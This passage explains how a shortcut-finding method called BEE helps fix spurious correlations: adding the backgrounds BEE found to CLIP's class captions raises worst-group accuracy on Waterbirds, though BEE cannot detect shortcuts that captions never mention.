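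Once a shortcut has a name, people can label it and use group DRO, or sometimes use a remedy that takes much less work. Păduraru and colleagues added the backgrounds BEE had found to the captions CLIP uses to classify Waterbirds, so that CLIP could match a bird in either setting. Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3% without further training of CLIP itself. BEE takes its list of candidate phrases from automatic captions of the training images, so it can't find shortcuts that would never appear in a caption, such as a faint trace of a camera or a compression setting.
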